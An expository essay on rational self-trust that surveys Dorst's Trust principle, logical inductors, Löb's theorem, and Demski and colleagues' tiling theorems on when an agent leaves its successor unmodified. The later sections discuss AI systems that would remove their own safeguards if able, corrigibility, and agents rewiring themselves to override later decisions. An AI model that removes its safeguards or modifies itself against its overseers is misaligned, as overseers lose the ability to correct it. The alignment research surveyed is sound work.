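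This bookie has to buy or sell at 90 cents in one world and 20 cents in the other. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone with total trust is safe from any bookie whose offers are the same in every world. They are inclined to doubt that losing to a bookie whose offers vary shows that a person is irrational, but say the issue needs more discussion. Their doubt seems reasonable here, because a price of 90 cents would reveal which population was better, and the modest credences don't reflect that information.

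They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. This result requires scoring estimates of quantities as well as credences in claims. If one scores only credences, by the usual measures, Simple Trust is enough. Some philosophers also try to derive the laws of probability and the rule of conditioning from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Carr (2019) argues that these derivations face problems if modesty can be rational, and that they succeed only if one gives up judging beliefs by their consequences for accuracy alone.

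### The clock as a counterexample

The unmarked clock is a good reason to allow modesty, but it is also an objection to Trust. Consider the claim that the clock reads either 12:16 or 12:18, again ignoring the remaining 1 percent. If it reads 12:17, the claim is false, and the rational credence in it is two thirds. If it reads 12:16, the claim is true, but the rational credence is only one third, because the woman should also take 12:15 and 12:17 seriously. The same holds for 12:18, with the times shifted. So the rational credence is above one half exactly when the claim is false. An expert with the rational credences would lose every even bet on it, just like the expert who always points away from the truth.

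Dorst concedes that natural models of the clock have this feature and counts it against them. He also accepts a controversial consequence of Trust, that anyone who should be sure of something should also be sure that she should be sure of it. The woman at the clock is sure that it doesn't read 12:19, but she thinks that if it reads 12:18, she shouldn't be sure of that. So one has to reject either Trust or this description of what her evidence supports. The description seems natural enough that the example counts against Trust as a general law of rationality. But a person can still ask whether she has total trust in a particular standard, because the theorem about decisions doesn't assume that she should have it.

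### Following a standard that one can't identify

The woman with the population question can be guided by the correct standard of reasoning without knowing which one it is, but she needs some opinion about how its verdicts correlate with the truth, such as the one in the first row of the earlier table. She can then treat a hint about what it would be rational to believe as evidence about population ethics itself.

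However, having total trust in the rational credences does not mean that she trusts her later self. Dorst stresses that his principle about decisions assumes that one *successfully* chooses the option the evidence supports. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that after her year of study she will have whichever credence is rational, 0.9 or 0.2, and a 20 percent chance that she will mistakenly have the other. Being able to place the even bet after the year is then worth 60 cents to her instead of a dollar. She still should not let her later self buy tickets at every price, for the same reason as when she thought the year might affect her like the pill.

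She may also want to trust her later self only about population ethics. Dorst and colleagues show that trust limited to one question can be weaker than strong self-trust, even if the person being trusted is certain of her own credences. For example, suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end the year at 0.7 or 0.3, and that she will be on the right side of one half nine times out of ten. Her later credences will then be too cautious. Strong self-trust fails because her present credence in the claim, given a later credence of 0.7, is 0.9. But she can still expect her later self to do at least as well as she would now on any fixed-price bet on the claim. Today she would refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. She would buy it if her credence rose to 0.7, and she now expects that purchase would gain her 30 cents on average.

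These calculations all depend on how closely she thinks rational credences track the truth. If Dorst is right, a standard that pointed away from the truth could not be the standard of rationality, so she knows that rational credences tend towards the truth, but very little about how strongly. A standard that favoured the right answer only 51 times in 100 would also tend towards the truth, and it would make the even bet worth two cents.

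## Self-trust learned from a record of success

People can find out how reliable their judgement is if they eventually learn the answers. Mathematicians often do, unlike the woman with the population question. A mathematician may be fairly confident of a conjecture for years before someone proves or refutes it, and after a few hundred conjectures she has a record that shows how far to trust her hunches. Roxanne's record for her fuel gauge was worthless because she took both the reading and the fuel level from the gauge. A proof is a better check because its validity doesn't depend on what the mathematician expected.

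*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a reasoner in this position. The algorithm gives a credence to every sentence in a formal language, revises them every day, and comes to trust its own later credences. Critch (2016), who helped develop it, presented it in a seminar as a candidate model of good reasoning with limited computing power.

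### A market in mathematical sentences

In the model, credences are prices. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each sentence φ, and has to buy or sell tickets at that price. The ticket is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

The reasoner also receives a growing list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to get its prices right well before the proofs arrive.

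Traders keep the prices reasonable. A trader is a program that reads all the prices up to and including today's and then places orders. Its running time on day n may grow like n² or n¹⁰, but not like 2ⁿ. So it can use any pattern that a fairly fast program can detect, but it can't carry out every long calculation whose result is being bet on.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a possible value for each way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one ticket a day. Once the proof appeared, each new ticket would bring a sure profit of 50 cents.

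A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will settle. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but the axioms don't determine which. A trader who has bought ten tickets on the first at 20 cents each and ten on the second at 30 cents each has paid $5 for tickets that are together worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. This condition is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which is too strict for anyone with logical uncertainty because a bookie could make a sure profit from them just by knowing a theorem they don't. Traders can make money from a logical inductor, but no efficient trader can keep doing so without limit.

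### A run of bad prices

Suppose that every day the market offers a new ticket that pays a dollar if a certain digit of pi is 7. The digits are so far into pi that no efficient program can compute them in time, although the list of proofs eventually settles each one. The market initially prices these tickets at 4 cents.

A trader buys one ticket at a time, waiting until a proof settles it before buying the next. If sevens turn up about one time in ten among the digits it bets on, 1,000 tickets at 4 cents each cost $40 and pay about $100. If the price stayed at 4 cents forever, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The price can't stay at 9 cents either, because a trader who buys whenever the price is below 9.5 cents would still gain about a cent per ticket. If the price were too high, other traders would profit by selling.

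Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each new ticket must approach 10 cents if no efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7. The market reaches this price without being given the assumption that the digits of pi look random. Once the price is near 10 cents, the trader who bought below 9.5 cents stops trading and keeps its winnings.

A similar argument applies to sentences that are easy to list but hard to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues use the analogy of two mathematicians, Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced results without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one long before proving it. Similarly, if an efficient program produces a new theorem every day, a logical inductor's price for each day's theorem approaches a dollar, even if the proofs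 take longer and longer to arrive.

### Setting the prices

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't include a method for finding such prices. The algorithm has to resist exploitation by every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many.

The algorithm starts from a list of programs that includes every efficient trader, and on day n it uses the first n. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of b dollars, shrinking the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than that in total. It then multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b), so that later traders and larger budgets count for less, and adds them all together into one combined trader.

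Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Suppose the price of each sentence the combined trader is buying goes up, and the price of each one it is selling goes down. A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, without jumping from buying to selling at some exact price, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds a close enough approximation to those prices.

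The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days. The budgets limit the copies' total weighted losses to $2. So if one copy made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, which is impossible.

By the same arithmetic, a copy of a trader with weight w can gain at most 3/w dollars. For the tenth trader on the list, the copy with a $1 budget has weight 1/2,048 and can gain at most $6,144. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. With limits this high, the market could misprice digits of pi for a very long time before a trader exploiting the errors reached its limit.

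### What the inductor expects of its later prices

The algorithm is a computer program, so its future outputs are mathematical facts. The market can therefore price sentences about them today, such as "The price of φ on day 1,000 will be above 90 cents." The inductor can learn about its own later prices in the same way it learns about the digits of pi.

Garrabrant and colleagues first prove an approximate version of the martingale condition. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, and let f(n) be some day after n, such as day 2n. On day n, the inductor has a price for φ_n and an expected value for the price of φ_n on day f(n). The difference between the two shrinks to zero as n grows.

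Their self-trust theorem is about thresholds. Roughly, given that the price of a sentence will later exceed p, the inductor's present credence in the sentence is at least about p:

$$P_n(\phi_n \mid P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p) \gtrsim p$$

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. The exact theorem replaces "exceeds p" with a weight w_n. This weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is above p + δ for some small margin δ, and rises steadily in between. Writing 1(φ_n) for a quantity that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

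$$E_n[\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\cdot w_n] \gtrsim p\cdot E_n[w_n]$$

For example, suppose the inductor assigns a 50 percent chance to the later price being well above 90 cents and a 50 percent chance to it being well below. Then a ticket that pays a dollar if the later price is above 90 cents *and* the sentence is true should cost at least about 45 cents today. But if the chance of the price exceeding 90 cents shrinks to zero, the theorem doesn't determine the probability the inductor assigns to the sentence conditional on the price exceeding 90 cents.

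*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". But the theorem is weaker than strong self-trust, which would determine the present credence exactly.

Skyrms's trades against someone without strong self-trust also work here, with "above 90 cents" in place of an exact figure. Ticket A pays a dollar if the later price of φ is above 90 cents, and ticket B pays only if φ is also true. If A costs 50 cents and B only 30, a trader can sell nine tenths of A and buy B. As before, it gains at least 15 cents whatever happens, because if it has to pay 90 cents on A, it can sell B for more than that. It can then repeat the trick with the next sentence in the series. (A real trader would also have to vary its orders continuously and limit the number of deals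 it had open at once.)

The trick doesn't work in reverse. If B cost 49 cents, the trader could sell B, buy nine tenths of A, and keep 4 cents. But if the later price of φ were 99 cents, the trader would collect 90 cents on A and pay 99 to buy back B, for an overall loss of 5 cents. This is why the theorem sets only a lower limit. Given that the later price of φ will be above 90 cents, the inductor can be more than 90 percent confident of φ, because that price may be well above 90 cents.

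### A sentence about its own price

Strong self-trust is too demanding for a reasoner who can think about her own credences. A technique of Gödel's lets one write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "On day 1,000, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents." If the price on that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false. But a reasoner with strong self-trust would still have a credence of 0.5 in the sentence on the supposition that its price that day will be 50 cents. Dorst's threshold condition would also fail, because a price of *at least* 50 cents also makes the sentence false.

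Garrabrant and colleagues give a human version. A woman's friend owns a very precise brain scanner and asks her how likely she thinks it is that "you will assign less than 80 percent to this claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow". If she becomes confident that the claim is true, she will make it false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, she will make it true. She can only keep her probability so close to 80 percent that she isn't sure whether the scanner will show it to be below 80.

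A logical inductor does the same. Over a long series of sentences like the one about 50 cents, each about its own price on its own day, those prices approach 50 cents. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above. If they could, no price would balance their orders. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision, and the price settles so close to 50 cents that they can't distinguish just above from just below.

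The gradual weight in the self-trust theorem prevents the same kind of problem. If the threshold is 48 cents and the margin is one cent, any later price above 49 cents gets full weight. The inductor expects the price to be extremely close to 50 cents, sometimes just below and sometimes just above, so it gives the sentence a credence of about 0.5, which is above the required 0.48. If the threshold is 50 cents, only prices that make the sentence false get any weight, so the left side of the formula is zero. The right side is also close to zero, because the inductor expects the price to be too close to the threshold to get much weight.

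So the inductor's credence in the sentence is near zero if it supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, and about one half if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents. Both answers seem correct. Under the first supposition the sentence is clearly false, and self-trust shouldn't require the inductor to believe it anyway.

Dorst's condition uses a threshold for a similar reason. An exact credence revealed who the expert was in his panel, just as an exact price reveals whether the sentence is true here. A lower limit was enough for the panel, but for a sentence about its own price the limit must also be blurred. Dorst's expert is whoever has the rational credences, whereas the inductor treats its own later prices as the expert.

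### Questions with answers and questions without

A trader can exploit a lack of self-trust even if φ is never proved or disproved, because it closes its deals at the later market price. The self-trust theorem therefore also covers sentences that no proof will ever settle. The inductor trusts its later prices for these sentences even though it has no record of having been right about them.

Garrabrant and colleagues have separate theorems connecting prices to the truth for sentences that do get answers. Suppose an efficient program can always find out how the earlier sentences in a series turned out before the inductor has to price the next one. Then the average difference between the prices and the truth shrinks to zero. This also holds for any part of the series that an efficient trader could pick out, such as the sentences priced above 80 cents. So the inductor can't keep overpricing one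 recognisable kind of sentence and offset the error by underpricing another.

Without such feedback, a record can be very misleading. In one of their examples, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of pi is even. A good reasoner who can't compute the digits gives every sentence a credence of 0.5, which is the best she can do. If the cluster of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, and she looks badly underconfident. If the next 10,000 are false, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are false, and she looks badly overconfident.

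A person's moral judgements may well be clustered like this. If the woman with the population question gives too much weight to her first reactions, dozens of her conclusions could be wrong for the same reason. Even if she had the correct answers to fifty moral questions, she might learn little more from them than from five.

Whether a question has an answer matters most when two inductors disagree. If a logical inductor's axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price for that sentence ends up strictly between $0 and $1. One such sentence is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that its axioms don't imply a contradiction. An inductor that uses those axioms learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length, but it never becomes certain of the general claim.

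The criterion doesn't determine a single final price for such sentences. Suppose two inductors use the same axioms but consider traders in different orders, and one ends up at 30 cents and the other at 60. A dealer could buy a ticket from the first and sell it to the second every day, making 30 cents each time, yet no trader could exploit either inductor by dealing with it alone.

This fits Demski's remark that two inductors need not trust each other on sentences that no proof will settle. To see why, we can apply the earlier trades to the first inductor and let the *second* inductor's later price determine whether the tickets pay. If that price passes 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents on A but has to sell B in the first market, where φ may still cost only 30 cents. The trader can count on a profit only if proofs eventually settle the matter in the second inductor's favour.

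Demski claims that two logical inductors should eventually trust each other where they get enough feedback, but his argument rests on an unpublished theorem, so his readers could not check it. The published results on feedback make the claim plausible, because neither inductor can keep making errors that an efficient trader could detect. However, they do not prove that either inductor will defer to the other.

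### A guarantee without a date

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. An inductor can have foolish prices for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite time. So no one can use the theorems to decide whether to trust its prices tomorrow.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar. Anyone could then find out whether a given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price outside one of the margins after the day named for it. If the sentence was provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it wasn't, its price would settle below a dollar and eventually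 fall outside a margin after the named day. But logicians have shown that no program can decide in general what is provable from axioms like these.

The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it has no way of selecting which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it captures only part of good reasoning about logical facts.

The inductor's trust also doesn't extend to its hardware, as in Demski's example of the cosmic ray. Its sentences about later prices refer to the algorithm's mathematical definition, and the list of proved sentences has no information about cosmic rays. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets this problem aside in its work on trust between earlier and later stages of an agent, treating the details of the hardware as unimportant so long as it runs the software faithfully. This division is sensible for engineers,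 who can test a computer's memory separately from its program. The woman with the population question can't do the same with her brain, because she has no separate statement of the program it is supposed to be running.

### A reasoner without her own definition

Some of this applies to her. The inductor has no description of good reasoning beyond its resistance to a large class of critics, and many of those critics need very little knowledge. A trader can profit from a price difference between a sentence and its double negation without interpreting either one. Similarly, a friend could notice that she ranks one population above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. He could tell her that something was wrong without having any view on population ethics, but he couldn't tell her which judgement to give up.

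The traders' method may not require claims that are true or false. *Market Logic I*, a later forum post, starts with a market in which the goods can be anything, with prices kept within a fixed range so that a stable set of prices exists. The woman's rankings might be goods in such a market. But traders can enforce self-trust only if they know which later prices belong to the same market.

The inductor's definition specifies which reasoning process is its own, so the only question left is whether to trust that process. The woman first has to say which process is hers. She could describe it as whatever leads to the beliefs she will have in a year, but that would include the effects of LSQ if someone put it in her coffee. Describing it as her own thinking, done well, excludes the drug, but she can't say what "well" means.

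## When an agent would leave its future self unmodified

Suppose the woman with the population question had a complete program for her own thinking, so she could tell which later thoughts were hers. She would still have to decide whether to leave that thinking alone. For example, she might be able to ask a friend to veto any conclusion she reaches when tired. Her decision depends on what she expects her later self to do as well as what she expects it to believe.

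She can't settle the matter by working through the program in her head, because that would take at least as long as the year of thought. Demski and colleagues therefore adopt a requirement from a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which they call the Vingean principle after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It requires any theory of this kind of trust to allow for someone who can't predict what the trusted agent will do and so has to approve of the agent on more abstract grounds.

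Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective at it. He adds that a chess player needs a similar belief about herself whenever she decides to think for another minute. She doesn't know what she will think of, but she wouldn't bother if she expected her further thinking to be aimed at losing.

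The rule can be broken in theory. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that can determine in advance the output of any computation, including the agent's own. No real agent has such a device, but one that did could easily trust its successor, because it would already know everything the successor was going to do.

### Löb's theorem

Deep Blue's programmers relied on ordinary judgement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent with a stricter standard, which acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent is thinking of building a successor that uses the same axioms and the same standard. The successor will one day have to decide whether to open a valve. By reading its program, the first agent can prove:

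- If the successor opens the valve, there is a proof that opening it is safe.

What it needs is slightly different:

- If the successor opens the valve, opening it is safe.

To get from one to the other, the agent has to prove that if there is a proof that opening the valve is safe, then opening it *is* safe. This looks like a formality. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is usually impossible. Let T be a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is

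$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove φ. Since the enlarged system is inconsistent only if T proves φ, it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

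So the agent can supply the missing step only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would have to do its successor's reasoning in advance for every decision the successor might face, which violates the Vingean principle. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The agent could add an axiom that everything provable in T is true. The resulting system is stronger, but the axiom covers only proofs in T, so a successor that used the stronger system would be just as hard to approve.

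The agent can't approve, in general, of a successor that relies on proofs the agent hasn't read, even though it accepts every proof it has read. Having the successor's complete program doesn't remove this obstacle, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. So if the woman with the population question insisted on proof, a complete description of her own thinking wouldn't be enough for her either.

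### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₁ be ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that ordinary arithmetic proves only truths, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ proves only truths, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the last agent has only ordinary arithmetic and can't approve a successor.

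Herreshoff found a way to continue such a chain forever, known as Marcello's Waterfall. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two drawbacks. First, each agent trusts the next one in the chain but not an exact copy of itself, so it would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Second, each agent procrastinates. Suppose its goal is for someone to press a button eventually. Today it can prove that its successor will see to this, so it doesn't need to press the button now. The successor reasons the same way tomorrow, and nobody ever presses the button.

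Two later designs, a modified version of the waterfall and "model polymorphism", avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the endless postponement. An agent that uses model polymorphism can approve an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals. It trusts the copy with future decisions but not with the decision it currently faces.

This restriction matters when a copy could save the agent work. Suppose a copy has finished a long calculation about a decision that the agent also faces, in the same circumstances, and has chosen an action. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, yet it can't take the same action on that basis alone. A commenter thought that it shouldn't. If being about to take an action were enough to show that it was safe, someone could name any action and tell the agent that it was about to take it, and the agent would conclude that the action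 was safe and take it. The workshop list now stipulates that the copy made its decision without imitating anyone. Under that condition, the copy has actually checked the action, and the agent's refusal to benefit from that seems like a defect.

A proof-based agent can have the same trouble with its *past* self. Suppose it runs out of memory, so it writes a theorem in a notebook after proving it. When it reads the note a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it can't generally conclude that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again. Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "I have proved φ", or on "I have proved that I can prove φ", as if it believed φ. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't help with the copy or the original obstacle, because the agent would have to know how many layers of "proved that" to ignore.

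Some agents with strict safety requirements would prefer to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe tomorrow. This suggests that the standard is wrong. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a technical report on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

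Demski has since lost interest in this approach. He thinks agents are better described as maximising expected value than as trying to prove every action safe. An agent that compares expected values only needs to find that leaving its successor alone is at least as good as changing it, rather than prove that the successor will never go wrong. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successor.

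### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues say that one agent, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. By this test, the woman who locks her purse away before taking the coin-toss pill does not trust her later self.

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on which modifications it could make. A woman with no purse to lock and no other way to control her later self would meet it trivially. She would also meet it if she were indifferent between interfering and not interfering, although she might then interfere on a whim.

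If every earlier stage of an agent trusts the later ones in this sense, its properties "tile", repeating from one stage to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor. Demski and colleagues hope to show that an AI system's safeguards would persist in this way. Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that people who build a system that would remove its safeguards if it could are in effect fighting it, because they have to make sure it never gets the chance. The definition also applies between different agents. People might ask whether they would want an AI system to be different, or whether the system would be content to let people change it, a property researchers call corrigibility.

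Trusting someone's beliefs does not guarantee trust of this kind. In a standard example, a being called Omega can predict a woman's choices perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks her for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads.

Before the toss, the expected value of being disposed to pay is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once she has seen heads, paying would only lose her $10, so she will refuse if she considers only her current situation. Her earlier self would therefore like to force her to pay, even though the later self has made no mistake about the coin and the earlier self would agree with all her beliefs. The results about the value of deciding later don't cover this case, because they assume that the payoff of an act in one situation doesn't depend on what the person would have done in another.

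Demski and colleagues therefore work with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent chooses its response to an observation by asking which response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Let p be its initial credences, u the value of the outcome, and π*(o) its response to observation o. The rule is

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname{argmax}_a\, E_p[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a]$$

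"Argmax" means the action a that makes the following quantity largest. With the initial credences, the coin still has an even chance of landing tails, so the agent pays.

### Choosing a whole plan at once

In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at once. The policy specifies what to do after every possible observation, including any self-modification. For this version, Demski and colleagues can prove tiling from one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires that a policy's value depend only on the behaviour that results from it. An environment could fairly punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in a particular programming language.

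The proof compares two robots. One rewires its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will behave differently tomorrow. The other holds the iron in the same way without touching its circuits, and tomorrow chooses to do what the new wiring would have made it do. By Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never *strictly* prefers one that involves self-modification.

Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying. An agent that has chosen a whole policy has no later decisions to make, so one part of it never has to trust another. It is as if the woman with the population question could write out today how she would respond to every argument she might meet in the coming year, and so didn't need the year to think.

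Dai's original version of the theory, which chooses one response at a time, is closer to her situation. But an agent that uses it can get stuck. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

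If the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects $4.50 from red and only $1 from green. So it presses red, and it may reason the same way on the second occasion. It distrusts its later self with good reason, so if it could rewire itself during the first choice to press green at the second, it would do so and collect $10.

The next theorem assumes that such traps don't occur. This assumption, Policy Coordination, requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button example violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse on each occasion. If Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness both hold, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this comes close to assuming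 the conclusion. Demski and colleagues describe the agent as trusting itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

### A robot in a greenhouse

With their third theorem, they try to derive the agent's trust from its knowledge of how it decides. To illustrate the assumptions, suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse. In the morning it can water the plants, hold a soldering iron without using it, or use the iron to install a wire that will make it close the vents in the evening. Without the wire, it will choose in the evening whether to close them, and by then it won't remember what it did in the morning. It estimates the value of each combination of actions as follows.

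| Morning action | Vents closed | Vents open |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | $10 | $6 |
| Hold the iron without using it | $8 | $4 |

The robot would do best to water the plants and close the vents. But suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will leave the vents open unless it installs the wire. Watering is then worth 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $6 = $7.60. If installing the wire is worth $8, the robot will do that instead.

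The theorem needs five assumptions to rule this out.

Under **Limited Self-Modification**, a modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and can't force a further modification. The wire qualifies because it affects only what the robot does in the evening. A wire that made the robot solder in more wires the next day would not qualify.

**Fine-Grained Fairness** is the assumption that modifying oneself is exactly as good as going through the same motions and then freely doing what the modification would have forced. Installing the wire is therefore worth $8, the same as holding the iron and then freely closing the vents. The assumption would fail if the greenhouse owner fined robots for having extra wires.

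**Action Coordination.** The robot is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of morning and evening actions. Here, closing the vents is better by $4 whatever happened in the morning. In the button example, red could look best on its own even though the best combination was green twice.

**Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The robot is certain that in the evening it will do whatever its decision rule recommends, though it doesn't have to know what that will be. This assumption excludes, for example, a suspicion that a faulty motor will leave the vents open regardless.

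**Faith in Joint Argmax** requires the robot to expect at least the value of the best combination, here $10, when it supposes that its evening action will be the one from that combination, whichever action that is. Suppose the robot hasn't yet compared its estimates, and gives a 60 percent chance that the comparison will favour open vents. If learning that the comparison favours open vents wouldn't raise its estimate of them, it expects only $7.60 from watering, and the assumption fails.

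In the proof, installing the wire is worth $8, the same as holding the iron and closing the vents anyway. That can't be better than the best combination, which is worth $10. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the robot expects at least $10 from watering the plants and then doing whatever the best combination requires. By Action Coordination, this amounts to watering and then doing whatever looks best in the evening. The robot is certain that it will do what looks best in the evening, so it can drop that condition and expect at least $10 from just watering the plants. This is more than the $8 from installing the wire, so the robot leaves its circuits unmodified.

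This theorem does respect the Vingean principle, at least formally. The robot never has to work out which evening action it will choose.

### What the theorem asks the agent to know

Demski and colleagues present their result as a mathematical sketch and call its restrictions on self-modification severe. They expect better theorems to relax these restrictions, but suspect that some limit will remain for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent permanently, the agent can't find out in any finite time how good the change was, because some of its consequences are always still to come.

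The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework in which it can do this without contradiction, but no feasible computer could carry out this reasoning.

The largest concession is the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Deep Blue's programmers expected it to play well, but they couldn't have said how good its twentieth move would be. The assumption also seems to contain much of the self-trust that the theorem was meant to explain. The robot with the uncompared estimates doesn't satisfy the assumption because it gives no weight to the fact that its own calculation favours open vents, just as the woman gave no weight to a belief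 from a coin-toss pill.

The theorem applies equally to a robot whose estimates are reversed. A robot that mistakenly believed open vents were better would leave its circuits alone and chill the plants every night. An agent that satisfied even a perfect tiling theorem would preserve bad judgement as reliably as good judgement, so people who want an AI system to keep its safeguards first have to give it the right ones.

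The woman with the population question can't take the last step of the robot's proof, because it requires abstract knowledge of her decision procedure that she lacks. She is certain to follow whatever procedure her brain carries out over the year, but she has no reason to expect it to make the best choice. She may well trust the procedure of thinking well, but she can't be certain that she will follow it. The robot can both be certain of following its decision rule and expect the rule to make the best choice, because the rule is a formula that refers to credences and values the robot already has.

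### Actions that might damage the agent

In the 2025 theorems, self-modifying actions form a separate class, and each is certain to have its intended effect. Real agents can also alter themselves by accident. In Demski's September 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. He considers it an incremental improvement.

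The greenhouse shows why this is more realistic. If the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that splashing water will damage its controls and leave the vents open, watering is worth 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $6 = $9.96, so it still has no reason to install the wire. If it puts the chance above 50 percent, watering is worth less than $8 and it will want the wire. The books the woman reads during her year carry a similar risk, even though reading them isn't explicitly a self-modification.

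An undated and unsigned research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the troublesome assumption. It lets the agent underestimate its future best choice by some amount ε, and shows that this error doesn't grow during the proof. Modifying itself can then look at most ε better to the agent than leaving itself unmodified. For the robot that expected $7.60 instead of $10, ε is $2.40, and the wire looks only 40 cents better.

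The note then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from the results. It argues that the agent's average error shrinks to zero, given some further conditions. In one version, learning what the agent does in one situation must not change the probability of what it does in another. This condition is not trivial. In the button example, someone who learns that the agent pressed red once might well expect it to press red again.

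Another version of the argument drops these conditions but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can learn the wire's value without installing it, because holding the iron and closing the vents has the same value. But it still has to leave the vents open occasionally, even if that kills the plants.

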